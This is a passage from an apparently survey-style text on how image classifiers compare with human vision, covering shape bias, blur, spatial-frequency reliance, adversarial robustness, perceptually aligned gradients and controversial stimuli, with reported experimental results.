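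The experiment shows that a model doesn't need to be generative to get these scores, but it is weaker evidence about why the generative models got them. Stable Diffusion received images 512 pixels wide and Parti received images 256 pixels wide, yet both had a shape bias above 90%, so something other than small input images must have raised it. Their error consistencies were only 0.26 and 0.23, no better than CLIP's on sharp images, so low resolution may still account for Imagen's human-like mistakes.

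### Why this amount of blur works

The eye blurs an image slightly, and the first stages of visual processing lose more detail. Vision scientists describe the combined effect with the contrast sensitivity function. For each spatial frequency, they find the lowest contrast at which a person can detect stripes and take its inverse. At long viewing times, people are most sensitive to medium frequencies. With very short exposures, the peak moves towards lower frequencies, and the function resembles a low-pass filter.

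Wolff and colleagues calculated this function for the benchmark's conditions, in which images covered 3 degrees of the visual field for 200 milliseconds. The Gaussian blur that fitted it best had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same width that gave CLIP its highest error consistency. The fit gives most weight to low frequencies because natural images contain far more of them. When they used the sensitivity function itself as the filter, error consistency was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best blur.

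Their explanation is that the blurred model receives roughly the same information as the people it is compared with. If they are right, people's shape bias in the cue-conflict test may also come partly from seeing each image for only 200 milliseconds. Their study doesn't include longer viewing times. With more time, people make fewer mistakes and a larger share of those mistakes come from lapses of attention, which makes error consistency hard to measure.

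### Accuracy against consistency

A model that makes no mistakes can't share any with people, so very high accuracy and very high error consistency are incompatible. Wolff and colleagues calculated the maximum error consistency for every possible number of right answers. For any given number, a model is most consistent with people if it gets right the images that most people got right. The highest error consistency they found was 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy rises towards 100%, the maximum falls to zero. The peak is well above the 0.43 that people reach with each other, because a model that follows the majority avoids individual people's slips.

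Some of the benefit of blurring may therefore come from lowering CLIP's accuracy to the human level. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee high error consistency. In the comparison by Jaini and colleagues, a smaller CLIP was 71% accurate, almost exactly matching people, but its error consistency with them was only 0.28.

Wolff and colleagues believe that the conflict has a cause besides the way kappa is calculated. They argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't. That is plausible for fine textures, but a machine could also beat people by using the same features with fewer mistakes.

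### Changing only the training objective

Imagen and CLIP differ in architecture, size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of learning to generate images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, from May 2026, describes a better-controlled experiment. It uses networks that assign a joint probability to an image x and a class c, which splits into two parts:

log p(x, c) = log p(c | x) + log p(x)

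The first part rewards correct labels, as in ordinary training, and the second rewards recognising which images are likely to occur. The researchers scaled the two parts to have similar influence, then weighted the first by 1 − α and the second by α. They trained 11 networks with the same architecture and data, varying α from 0 to 1.

Shape bias rose with α and came close to 70% in the best mixed networks. All the ImageNet networks received their images in the same form, so differences in input resolution can't explain the increase. The researchers' explanation is that a patch of texture is often enough to predict a label, but a network that models whole images has to represent how their parts fit together.

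The generative objective could still work partly by suppressing fine detail. When the researchers repeatedly adjusted cue-conflict images to raise the probability that high-α networks assigned to them, the fine texture faded and the shape remained. These adjustments raised shape bias further without retraining. The researchers didn't measure which frequencies the networks use, so their results can't separate this explanation from their own.

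On all six of the study's measures of human-likeness, the best network had an intermediate α. The best value ranged from 0.3 for agreement with human maps of important regions to 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. Results at α = 1 were poor partly because the classification layer received no training at that setting. Error consistency was highest at intermediate values of α but stayed below Imagen's. None of the six measures involved adversarial attacks.

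### The frequencies that people need

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, looked for a direct link between frequency and robustness. They tested 14 people and 76 networks on grey, low-contrast photographs. They added noise confined to a one-octave frequency band to each image, then found how strong the noise had to be to reduce accuracy to 50%. If weak noise in a band does this, the observer must depend on that band. They fitted a curve to the results for seven bands to get what they call the observer's channel.

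The human channel was one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found similarly narrow channels for reading letters and detecting stripes. The networks' channels were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide, so noise that people hardly noticed could ruin the networks' accuracy.

Networks with narrower channels had more shape bias. The channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51% of the variation in shape bias. But in a series of ten ResNet-50s with increasingly strong adversarial training, the more robust networks had wider channels, further from the human one. The three properties explained 66% of the variation in robust accuracy in this series, though with only ten networks, three unrelated properties would explain about a third by chance.

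The widening may also be partly an artefact. If a network's accuracy is barely above 50% without noise, a little noise of any frequency will push it below 50%, which makes the network's channel look wide. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unattacked images, so it could make the channel look wider in this way. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's channel to match the human channel might make the network more robust.

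The results from Subramanian and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the benefits of blurring. A blur of 2.5 pixels removes most of the band from 28 to 56 cycles, yet it made CLIP's mistakes more like people's. The difference may come from the experimental methods. Subramanian and colleagues gave people unlimited time and added noise instead of removing frequencies, and they point out that adding noise and removing frequencies give different results even in people. The "human" frequencies evidently depend on how researchers show the images.

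### Networks guided by brain recordings

Three years later, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the suggestion about narrower channels in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks they knew to be more robust than usual. These networks had been trained both to classify images and to match activity recorded in one of seven areas of the human visual system. Networks guided by later areas, which are more involved in recognising objects, were harder to fool. Networks guided by random signals or by recordings for the wrong images didn't show this benefit.

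To find out which frequencies each network relied on, the researchers attacked it with perturbations limited to 4/255 and measured how the successful ones were spread over the octaves. Because their size is limited, these perturbations should be concentrated at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. For every network, they contained more high frequencies than low ones. But the perturbations that fooled the more robust networks had a larger share between 28 and 56 cycles (rank correlation 0.98) and below 3.5 cycles (0.87), and a smaller share above 56 cycles (−0.81). These correlations cover only ten networks, and the researchers used attacks to measure both robustness and frequency reliance, so the two may be linked for reasons unrelated to human-like vision.

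Shao and colleagues then changed the frequencies directly by training new ResNet-18s, without brain recordings, on a mix of ordinary photographs and photographs in which only a chosen band was intact. In the other bands, they shifted the stripes at random, which keeps the amount of each frequency but destroys the picture they form. They altered 30% of the images in one version and 50% in another.

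Training with the human band intact made the networks rely on it more, as intended, but also made them easier to fool, and the stronger version of this training made them easier still to fool. Training with low frequencies intact made the networks only slightly harder to fool, and only in some versions, even though it shifted their frequency use much further than brain guidance had. Networks trained to use both bands were still easier to fool than ordinary ones.

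The researchers also destroyed one band and left the rest intact. Losing the human band reduced robustness, but losing the lowest frequencies reduced it more. Only one of the new networks, a low-frequency version, came closer to the brain recordings in how it represented the similarities between images. The change was slight and appeared for two of the three brain areas tested.

The small benefit of low frequencies seems to depend on the method. It disappeared when Shao and colleagues filtered the images instead of scrambling them. A conference abstract from the same project, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (2026), reports no improvement from either band with filtering and added noise.

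They conclude that human-like frequency use is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations. A frequency band contains both useful and fragile patterns, and training a network to use the band doesn't determine which it picks up. The networks were small and distinguished only 50 classes, so larger ones might respond differently. A fixed filter built into the network might also work better than altered training images. Earlier researchers reported more robustness with a built-in blur, but Shao and colleagues warn that such a filter changes the gradients an attacker follows, so the reported gain may come from a weaker attack.

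### What a high shape bias can show

A shape-bias score depends on both the model and how its input was prepared. One CLIP model, with its parameters unchanged, scored 60% on sharp images and 96% on blurred ones. The wording of the text prompts also affects the score. Jaini and colleagues tested a CLIP model that scored 80% when they described each class with a single prompt and 57% when they averaged over 80 prompts.

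A model that has a high score and names the shape on a large share of the images must be able to recognise those shapes. Blurring can't teach a model anything, so CLIP had already learned whatever shapes it recognised in the blurred images. This fits the earlier finding that networks represent more about shape than their answers to sharp images show.

The score can't show whether a training method improved a model's knowledge of shapes or only made it less sensitive to fine texture. If the new model's advantage over an ordinary one disappears when both are tested on equally blurred images, loss of fine detail is probably enough to explain it. Visual anagrams provide another check, because a network can't solve them just by ignoring texture.

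A high shape-bias score is also not good evidence of robustness. Blurring raised CLIP's shape bias by 36 points but lowered its accuracy on distorted images, and among 48 versions of ResNet-50, shape bias didn't explain how well the networks generalised. Wolff and colleagues didn't attack the blurred model, so their experiment doesn't show whether it is harder to fool. A proper test would let the attacker follow gradients through the blur and put the perturbation into coarse patterns that survive it.

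## Input gradients that look like the class

The gradients that attackers follow also show what a network responds to. The input gradient of a class score is the list of its slopes with respect to every pixel value:

∇ₓ f_t(x) = (∂f_t/∂x₁, ∂f_t/∂x₂, …, ∂f_t/∂x_n)

Here f_t(x) is the score for class t, and n is the number of pixel values. A large positive entry in the gradient means that slightly raising the corresponding pixel value would raise the score. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture.

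They can also follow it with projected gradient descent. Starting from a photograph, they repeat the step

x ← x + α ∇ₓ f_t(x)

where α is a small step size. This is a targeted attack with a limit large enough to change the picture visibly. Suppose the photograph shows a cow and the target is "dog". With an ordinary network, the score for "dog" soars while the picture only gets grainier. With a robust network, the cow begins to acquire a dog's muzzle and ears. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, gave the second pattern its name.

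### From noisy gradients to generated pictures

An early sign came from *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which trained networks to keep their input gradients small. When attacked, these networks made mistakes that people rated as more legitimate than those of other networks.

Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, even though the gradients were only scaled and clipped. When the researchers let attacks on these networks change images far more than the training limit allowed, the altered images often looked like members of another class. They described these experiments as only exploratory.

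A year later, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used the effect to generate pictures. The method started from a random blur with the average colours and layout of a class, then followed a robust ResNet-50's gradient towards that class. It also filled in missing parts of photographs and turned sketches into realistic animals.

On ImageNet, the generated pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, higher than the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But this score rewards pictures that another classifier labels confidently, and pictures made by raising a class score are adversarial examples, which may also raise that other classifier's confidence. The generated pictures did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is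 better).

The classifier behind these pictures was only 45% accurate, so recognisable gradients don't require an accurate network. They also don't guarantee that the network relies on the object. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a network trained on too simple a task may rely on the background instead, and they saw this in some robust classifiers trained only to tell horses from zebras.

### Robustness without attacks, and attacks without much robustness

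These networks had all trained on attacked images, which might have caused the effect directly. Kaur and colleagues therefore tried randomised smoothing, a defence that doesn't need such training. It averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = average of f(x + η), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Averaging a classifier's output over noisy copies of an image x makes the output change slowly as x changes, which allows a proof that the answer stays the same within some ℓ2 distance. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, smoothed it with σ = 0.5, and changed images along its gradient by an ℓ2 distance of up to 40, more than six times the distance produced by changing every pixel value by 4/255. Recognisable features of the target class appeared here too. More noise, which makes the network more robust but less accurate,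 tended to produce a single object, while less noise scattered parts of the object across the picture.

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues studied much weaker adversarial training in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020). They trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of different sizes and measured accuracy under a ten-step attack.

| Attack limit in training | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
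|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Even the network trained at 1/255 had gradients that followed the objects, and large attacks on it produced pictures that often resembled another class. Yet it misclassified more than 95% of images under attacks at the standard CIFAR-10 limit. Recognisable gradients are therefore weak evidence that a network will resist attacks of the usual size. They did come with some robustness, since a third of this network's answers were still right at 4/255, compared with almost none of the ordinary network's.

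Weak adversarial training also helped on unfamiliar images. Networks trained on photographs of house numbers were 54.0% accurate on handwritten digits after ordinary training, 76.0% after adversarial training at 1/255, and 69.3% after adversarial training at 8/255. Training with random noise instead of attacks gave 74.7%, so most of the gain didn't require adversarial training.

More recent work mostly supports the view that gradients become more recognisable as robustness rises. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports this tendency in attacks that reconstruct training data from a model, where recognisable gradients are a disadvantage because they leak private information.

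Most judgements that input gradients look like the class come from researchers looking at pictures. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about human alignment rested mostly on such visualisations, and calls for tests with people. Gaziv and colleagues later ran such a test, in which they followed a robust network's input gradients to make perturbations that changed most people's answers.

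### Training the gradients directly

If robust networks have recognisable gradients, would giving a network recognisable gradients make it robust? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a second term to the usual loss:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x) + λ Σ_t [1 − cos(∇ₓ f_t(x), g(x, t))]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The target gradient g(x, t) is a direction of change that should make image x look more like class t, and λ sets the weight of the second term. This term compares only directions, so it doesn't directly penalise large gradients. The network never trains on attacked images; adversarial training would have made the test circular.

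Nobody knows the correct g(x, t), so the researchers tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the image towards a representative r_t of the target class:

g(x, t) = r_t − x

The representative was an arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the image of that class most similar to x, pixel by pixel, in a limited sample. The fourth substitute came from a diffusion model. Such a model estimates the score function, ∇ₓ log p(x), which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule,

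∇ₓ log p(t | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | t) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

If the class is "cow", the right-hand side is the direction that makes the image more probable as a picture of a cow, minus the direction that makes it more probable as a picture of anything. The difference should be the part specific to cows. Diffusion models work on noisy images, and the researchers had to choose a medium amount of noise. With too little, the two terms nearly cancel, and with too much, the result has little to do with the original picture.

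The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients towards the nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
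| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four kinds of target gradient made the network much more robust but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Raising λ made the gradients look more like the target classes and also raised robust accuracy. Adding the gradient term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% at 8/255. Under ℓ2 attacks, which the training had not included, it raised accuracy from 57.41% to 62.66%.

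In some settings, the diffusion-based gradients did better than adversarial training. A vision transformer reached 61.02% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 42.99% for an adversarially trained one. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, a ResNet-18 reached 43.53% at 4/255, compared with 28.30%. But adversarial training is known to do badly with so little data, and these adversarially trained networks were trained without a diffusion model. Adversarial training has done much better with synthetic training images, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' record network for CIFAR-10.

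The gains were smaller on harder tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, diffusion-based gradients gave 25.21% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but only 5.50% under ℓ∞ attacks.

Directions towards the crude substitutes gave most of the ℓ2 robustness that the diffusion model gave, even though the average of thousands of horse photographs is a brownish blur and a single photograph contains one particular horse on one particular background. The benefit may therefore come largely from replacing noise-like gradients with smooth, image-like ones, whether or not they depict what people use to recognise a horse. A good control would use target directions that are equally smooth but unrelated to the class.

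### Could the gains be gradient masking?

Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence only disrupts the gradients an attacker follows. A method that trains those gradients may be suspected of this.

Several results count against gradient masking as the explanation for the diffusion-trained network's robustness. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Doubling the ℓ∞ limit to 16/255 lowered the network's accuracy to 1.92%, as one would expect if the attacks worked properly. Ganz and colleagues also tried distortions that need no gradients, so masking can't produce an advantage on them. The network was 51.54% accurate under a blurring attack and 42.59% under one that adds black and white specks, compared with 28.03% and 29.86% for the network adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks.

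Recognisable gradients don't guarantee that a classifier is robust. Tsipras and colleagues defended adversarial training by arguing that an attacker who follows such gradients does reach another class. But *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) describes a defence that produced cat-like features when an unlimited attack optimised a blank image towards "cat", and that also did well under AutoAttack, yet a stronger attack showed that it wasn't robust. Gradients can evidently be informative for large changes to an image and still mislead an attacker who may make only small ones.

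AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate robustness. Boytsov (2025) built randomised combinations of networks that scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack adapted to them. Ganz and colleagues' networks are plain classifiers with no randomness, so a drop that large seems unlikely, but an adapted attack might still lower their scores.

A further complication, already familiar from heat maps, is that gradients can change while predictions stay the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to guide an image generator, cites a 2021 result to this effect. One way to change only the gradients is to add the same function h(x) to every class score. Softmax cancels it:

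exp(f_t + h) / Σ_k exp(f_k + h) = exp(f_t) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Adding the same function h(x) to every class score changes each score's input gradient by ∇ₓ h(x) but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the network's robustness, unchanged. A network's score gradients could come to look more like the class partly through a shared term of this kind. Gradients that resemble the class therefore don't logically imply robustness, and the link that Ganz and colleagues found is empirical.

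### Edges and gradient size on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, studied the question on full ImageNet with a Swin-B transformer. They noticed that an ordinary network's gradients are strongest in the flat parts of a photograph, while a robust network's are strongest along edges. They then trained a network to align its class gradients with a map of each photograph's edges.

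They also trained one simply to have small gradients. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about δ · ∇ₓ L, and an attacker who may change each pixel value by at most ε can make this as large as

ε · ‖∇ₓ L‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Shrinking that sum limits what a small attack can achieve. In an ordinary Swin-B it averaged 3,892, and in an adversarially trained one, 37.

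| Swin-B training | No attack | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Correlation of gradients with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 |
| Gradients aligned with edges | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 |
| Small gradients | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.56 |

Aligning the gradients with edges gave about 60% of the robustness of adversarial training, without training on any attacked images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. Because it is a controlled intervention on a large dataset, it carries more weight than a correlation between existing models. However, the edge map is the same for every class, and in a photo of a cow, it includes the edges of the fences and trees behind it. The training therefore taught the network to respond along contours rather than to the features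 that distinguish a cow. It may also have made the gradients smaller. Versions that aligned the loss gradient or the heat map with edges, instead of the class gradient, did not work well.

The network trained only for small gradients had a slightly lower correlation with edges than the edge-trained one but was far more robust. Gradient size seems to matter more than resemblance, and keeping gradients small was enough to make them image-like. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) explains that researchers had become sceptical of small-gradient defences because several had only obscured the gradients. In this case, accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the attack limit grew, which suggests the gradients were not obscured. The method also needs smooth activation functions, the simple operations a network applies between layers. A ResNet-50 reached 30.00%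 accuracy under AutoAttack with a smooth function and 6.82% with the usual kind, which has a sharp corner.

### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Penalising large gradients gives a network no information about what an object looks like, yet it produces recognisable gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and the paper treats this part as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Some small changes to a photograph of a cow, such as turning the cow's head a little, stay on the surface. Most changes, such as adding television static, lead off it.

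They call a network relatively robust off the manifold if little of its response to random noise comes from the part of the noise that leaves the surface. For very small noise u, the network's output changes by about ∇f · u. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, and the share due to leaving the surface is

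‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. A network for which this share is small therefore has a gradient lying almost entirely along the surface. Following such a gradient turns one natural-looking image into another, at least at first.

Robust training favours gradients that point along the surface on which the training photographs lie, even though its penalties treat all directions alike. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient, for example, is the sum of a part along the surface and a part off it. A network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell cows from dogs, so shrinking the first part eventually reduces accuracy. The second part can shrink without reducing accuracy on the training photographs, because they all lie on the surface.

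To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They measured recognisability by comparing each network's gradient with the score ∇ₓ log p(x | y) from a diffusion model, using a similarity measure that tracks human judgements well.

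The results fell into three ranges of training strength. With weak robust training, the networks were accurate but still sensitive to changes that leave the surface, and their gradients looked like noise. With stronger training, this sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same, and the gradients came to resemble the score. Past a certain point, the networks also stopped responding to changes along the surface, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less recognisable. The pattern was similar across training methods, and a decline at high robustness also appeared on a 64-pixel version of ImageNet.

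The third regime resembles the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues described, in which a network ignores changes that matter to people. Because of this regime, more robustness doesn't always bring more alignment. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that training shouldn't aim for more robustness than the best possible classifier would have.

Their account of meaning relies on that ideal classifier, which knows the true probability of every class. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of the label. They then prove that the ideal classifier's gradients lie entirely in the signal. In an experiment that added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST digits, the effect of noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, was much smaller for a robust network than for an ordinary one.

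But the signal is whatever predicts the label. If cows mostly stand on grass, the grass is part of the signal, and the theory doesn't predict that a robust network will ignore it. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that with many varied classes, the background may carry class information and there may be no distractor. Their account can therefore explain why gradients look like natural images, but not why they would highlight the evidence a person would use. Consistent with this, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training often increases reliance on backgrounds.

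The account also doesn't fully explain robust training, since the researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that such training produces the effect. And it describes how networks behave near natural images. Salvatore and colleagues examined the much larger set of images that CIFAR-10 networks confidently assign to a class. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions of variation in this set matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

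### Aligned with the target, but not recognisable

The difference between a high score and a recognisable picture is easy to measure with CLIP-type models. Attackers change an image until its embedding is close to that of a text such as "a photo of a dog", then often cite this closeness as proof that the image now means "dog". Yang and Zhou tested this claim with an independent classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels.

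Write z_c for the judge's score for class c. The margin of target class a is

m_a = z_a − log(average of exp(z_c) over all other classes c)

The evidence score is how much the attack raises this margin for the target class, minus the average rise for 16 other classes chosen at random. The subtraction removes changes that would favour any class, such as those that occur when the attack merely disrupts the judge's classifications. For comparison, Yang and Zhou blended photographs half and half with real pictures of the target class. These blends scored 5.37, and 4.65 in a repeat with other images.

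The table shows attacks with a limit of 64/255, on 300 image-target pairs per model. FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES are versions of CLIP with added adversarial training. SigLIP is similar to CLIP but has a different training objective.

| Model attacked | Closeness to target text | Evidence according to the judge | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
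| FARE | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| PMG | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |

Attacks on CLIP brought images closest to the target text, but the judge could recognise almost nothing in them. In a separate comparison, a stronger, 100-step attack on CLIP raised the closeness from 0.49 to 0.63 but lowered the evidence from 0.75 to 0.61. In the robust models, images that moved closer to the target also tended to show more evidence of it (correlations of 0.24 to 0.51), while in CLIP the correlation was about zero.

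None of the models reached the original blend level of 5.37, though PMG and TeCoA passed the repeated one, so Yang and Zhou leave open whether these attacks recover the target. The comparison also used existing models that differ in more than robustness, so we can't conclude from it that adversarial training caused the difference.

No people took part, and a judge network might detect patterns that people can't see. The closest human evidence still comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who used a robust classifier to make perturbations less than a third of the ℓ2 size that a limit of 64/255 allows. People might therefore recognise the target in some of Yang and Zhou's images too, but robust CLIP models may not add the same features as robust classifiers.

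## Whether robust models draw category boundaries where people do

A network's gradients show how it responds when one image changes a little, but not which of all possible images it would label "cow". A category boundary separates images that get one label from images that get another. Two observers can agree about every ordinary photograph and still have different boundaries, because ordinary photographs rarely lie close to a boundary.

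Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, compared where people and classifiers draw the line between a duck and a rabbit. They had an image generator blend the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit" in various proportions, then tested people and eight ImageNet classifiers on the 300 resulting images. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near the middle of the scale. The classifiers generally switched earlier, while the blend still contained more duck than rabbit. These were ordinary classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether robust ones would switch closer to where people do.

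### What adversarial training leaves undecided

Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable within a fixed distance of each training photograph. With the usual ImageNet limit, that distance is less than 5% of the typical distance between two photographs. If someone gradually turned a training photograph of a lion into one of a race car, the image would soon pass that limit. For most of the remaining change, the training doesn't directly specify where the network should stop classifying the image as a lion.

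The usual definition of robustness requires little. A classifier could satisfy it by correctly labeling every natural photograph, and every image within the attack limit of a photograph, while labeling everything else "cow". Its robust accuracy would be 100%, even though it would call television static, a blank screen and a pencil drawing of a bicycle "cow". Such a classifier is possible as long as photographs from different classes don't lie very close together, and in the standard collections they almost never do.

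Robust models can also misplace the boundary within the range of small changes they are trained to ignore. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024), Yeats, Darwin and colleagues used a diffusion model to make small changes to images that altered their true class. Robust models did very poorly on the altered images because they had become insensitive to the changes that determined the class. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same failure on handwritten digits.

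### Making two models disagree

To find out where boundaries differ, researchers need images on which they lead to different answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed making such images on purpose. A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two models confidently disagree about its class. In its simplest form, the score to maximise is

c(x) = min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) }

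where model A should see class a and model B should see class b. If A gives "seven" a probability of 90% and B gives "three" a probability of 80%, the score is 0.8.

The models can't both be right, so people's answers will always contradict at least one of them. An ordinary attack relies on the assumption that the altered image keeps its original label, which fails if the change is large. A controversial stimulus doesn't rely on this assumption, so it can be anywhere in image space.

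Golan and colleagues started from random noise and made 720 controversial images, each designed to make two models disagree about which digit it showed. They used nine models of handwritten digits, and thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images mostly looked meaningless to people. When one was adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit, traces of a digit appeared, and people tended to see the digit that the robust model had named. But a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like, predicted people's answers best. On CIFAR-10, a hybrid of a generative model and a classifier did best.

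Reznik and colleagues point out a weakness in this method. When both models were robust, the images often showed nothing people could recognise. A classifier trained to tell lions from race cars hasn't learned to tell either from meaningless patterns, so how it labels such patterns is weak evidence about the boundary between the two classes.

### Disputed pictures that people can classify

Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only images that the generator BigGAN can produce. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a set of class weights into a picture. For each pair of models and each pair of classes, they searched over the 128 numbers and two more that controlled how BigGAN blended the two classes. The resulting images don't always look natural, but they all contain object-like forms.

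Suppose one network should see class A and the other class B. The search minimised

L = −log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes in play. If both probabilities are 90%, L is about 0.2. If one is 99% and the other 1%, L is 4.6, so the search can't succeed by convincing only one network.

The search used an evolutionary algorithm that ran for up to 500 rounds. In each round, it tried 22 candidate pictures and shifted the next candidates towards those with the lowest L. It used only the networks' outputs, so misleading gradients would have given a network no advantage.

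The four networks in the search had all been trained on attacks of up to 4/255. The researchers chose four animal classes (lion, golden retriever, indigo bird and tailed frog) and four vehicle classes (race car, military plane, container ship and garbage truck). There are 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair of networks, and four networks form six pairs. The researchers kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination of class assignment and network pair, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

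Sixty people took part online, and each judged 168 of the pictures, so every picture received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two disputed labels, such as "lion" and "race car", and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit.

The table shows how often each network's choice matched a participant's, using only the pictures made to set that network against another.

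| Network | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack at 4/255 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |

When ten people chose between two labels for a picture, the majority answer of nine predicted the tenth person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Ambiguous pictures don't explain the networks' results. On pictures that all ten people had classified the same way, the networks still matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%. On a score from −1 to 1 that also takes confidence into account, the relation was weak for the two convolutional networks (0.10 for ResNet-101 and 0.15 for ConvNeXt-L) and not statistically significant for the two transformers.

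### What the design fixed in advance

For each picture, two networks gave opposite answers and people had to choose one of those answers, so each human judgement matched exactly one network. Each network was compared on the same number of pictures, so the four networks' average agreement with people had to be 50%.

If one network had drawn its boundaries where people do, it would have won nearly every dispute with the other three. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial human answers from each network's own predictions, with as much disagreement between participants as in the real data. The network used to generate the answers then scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. With real people, no network came out ahead. The most uneven split within any pair was 57.9% to 42.1%, and no split differed significantly from an even one.

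The result therefore shows that none of the four has human-like boundaries, at least between these classes. It doesn't show how large the mismatch is, because four networks with only a few small faults each would also score about 50% if the search were good enough to find those faults. The search succeeded for every pair of networks and every assignment of classes, mostly with pictures on which people agreed, and this counts against all four.

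### Pictures made for other models

Pictures that were not made for the network being tested give a fairer measure of the size of the gap. When the same four networks were each tested on pictures made from pairs of the other three, they matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time.

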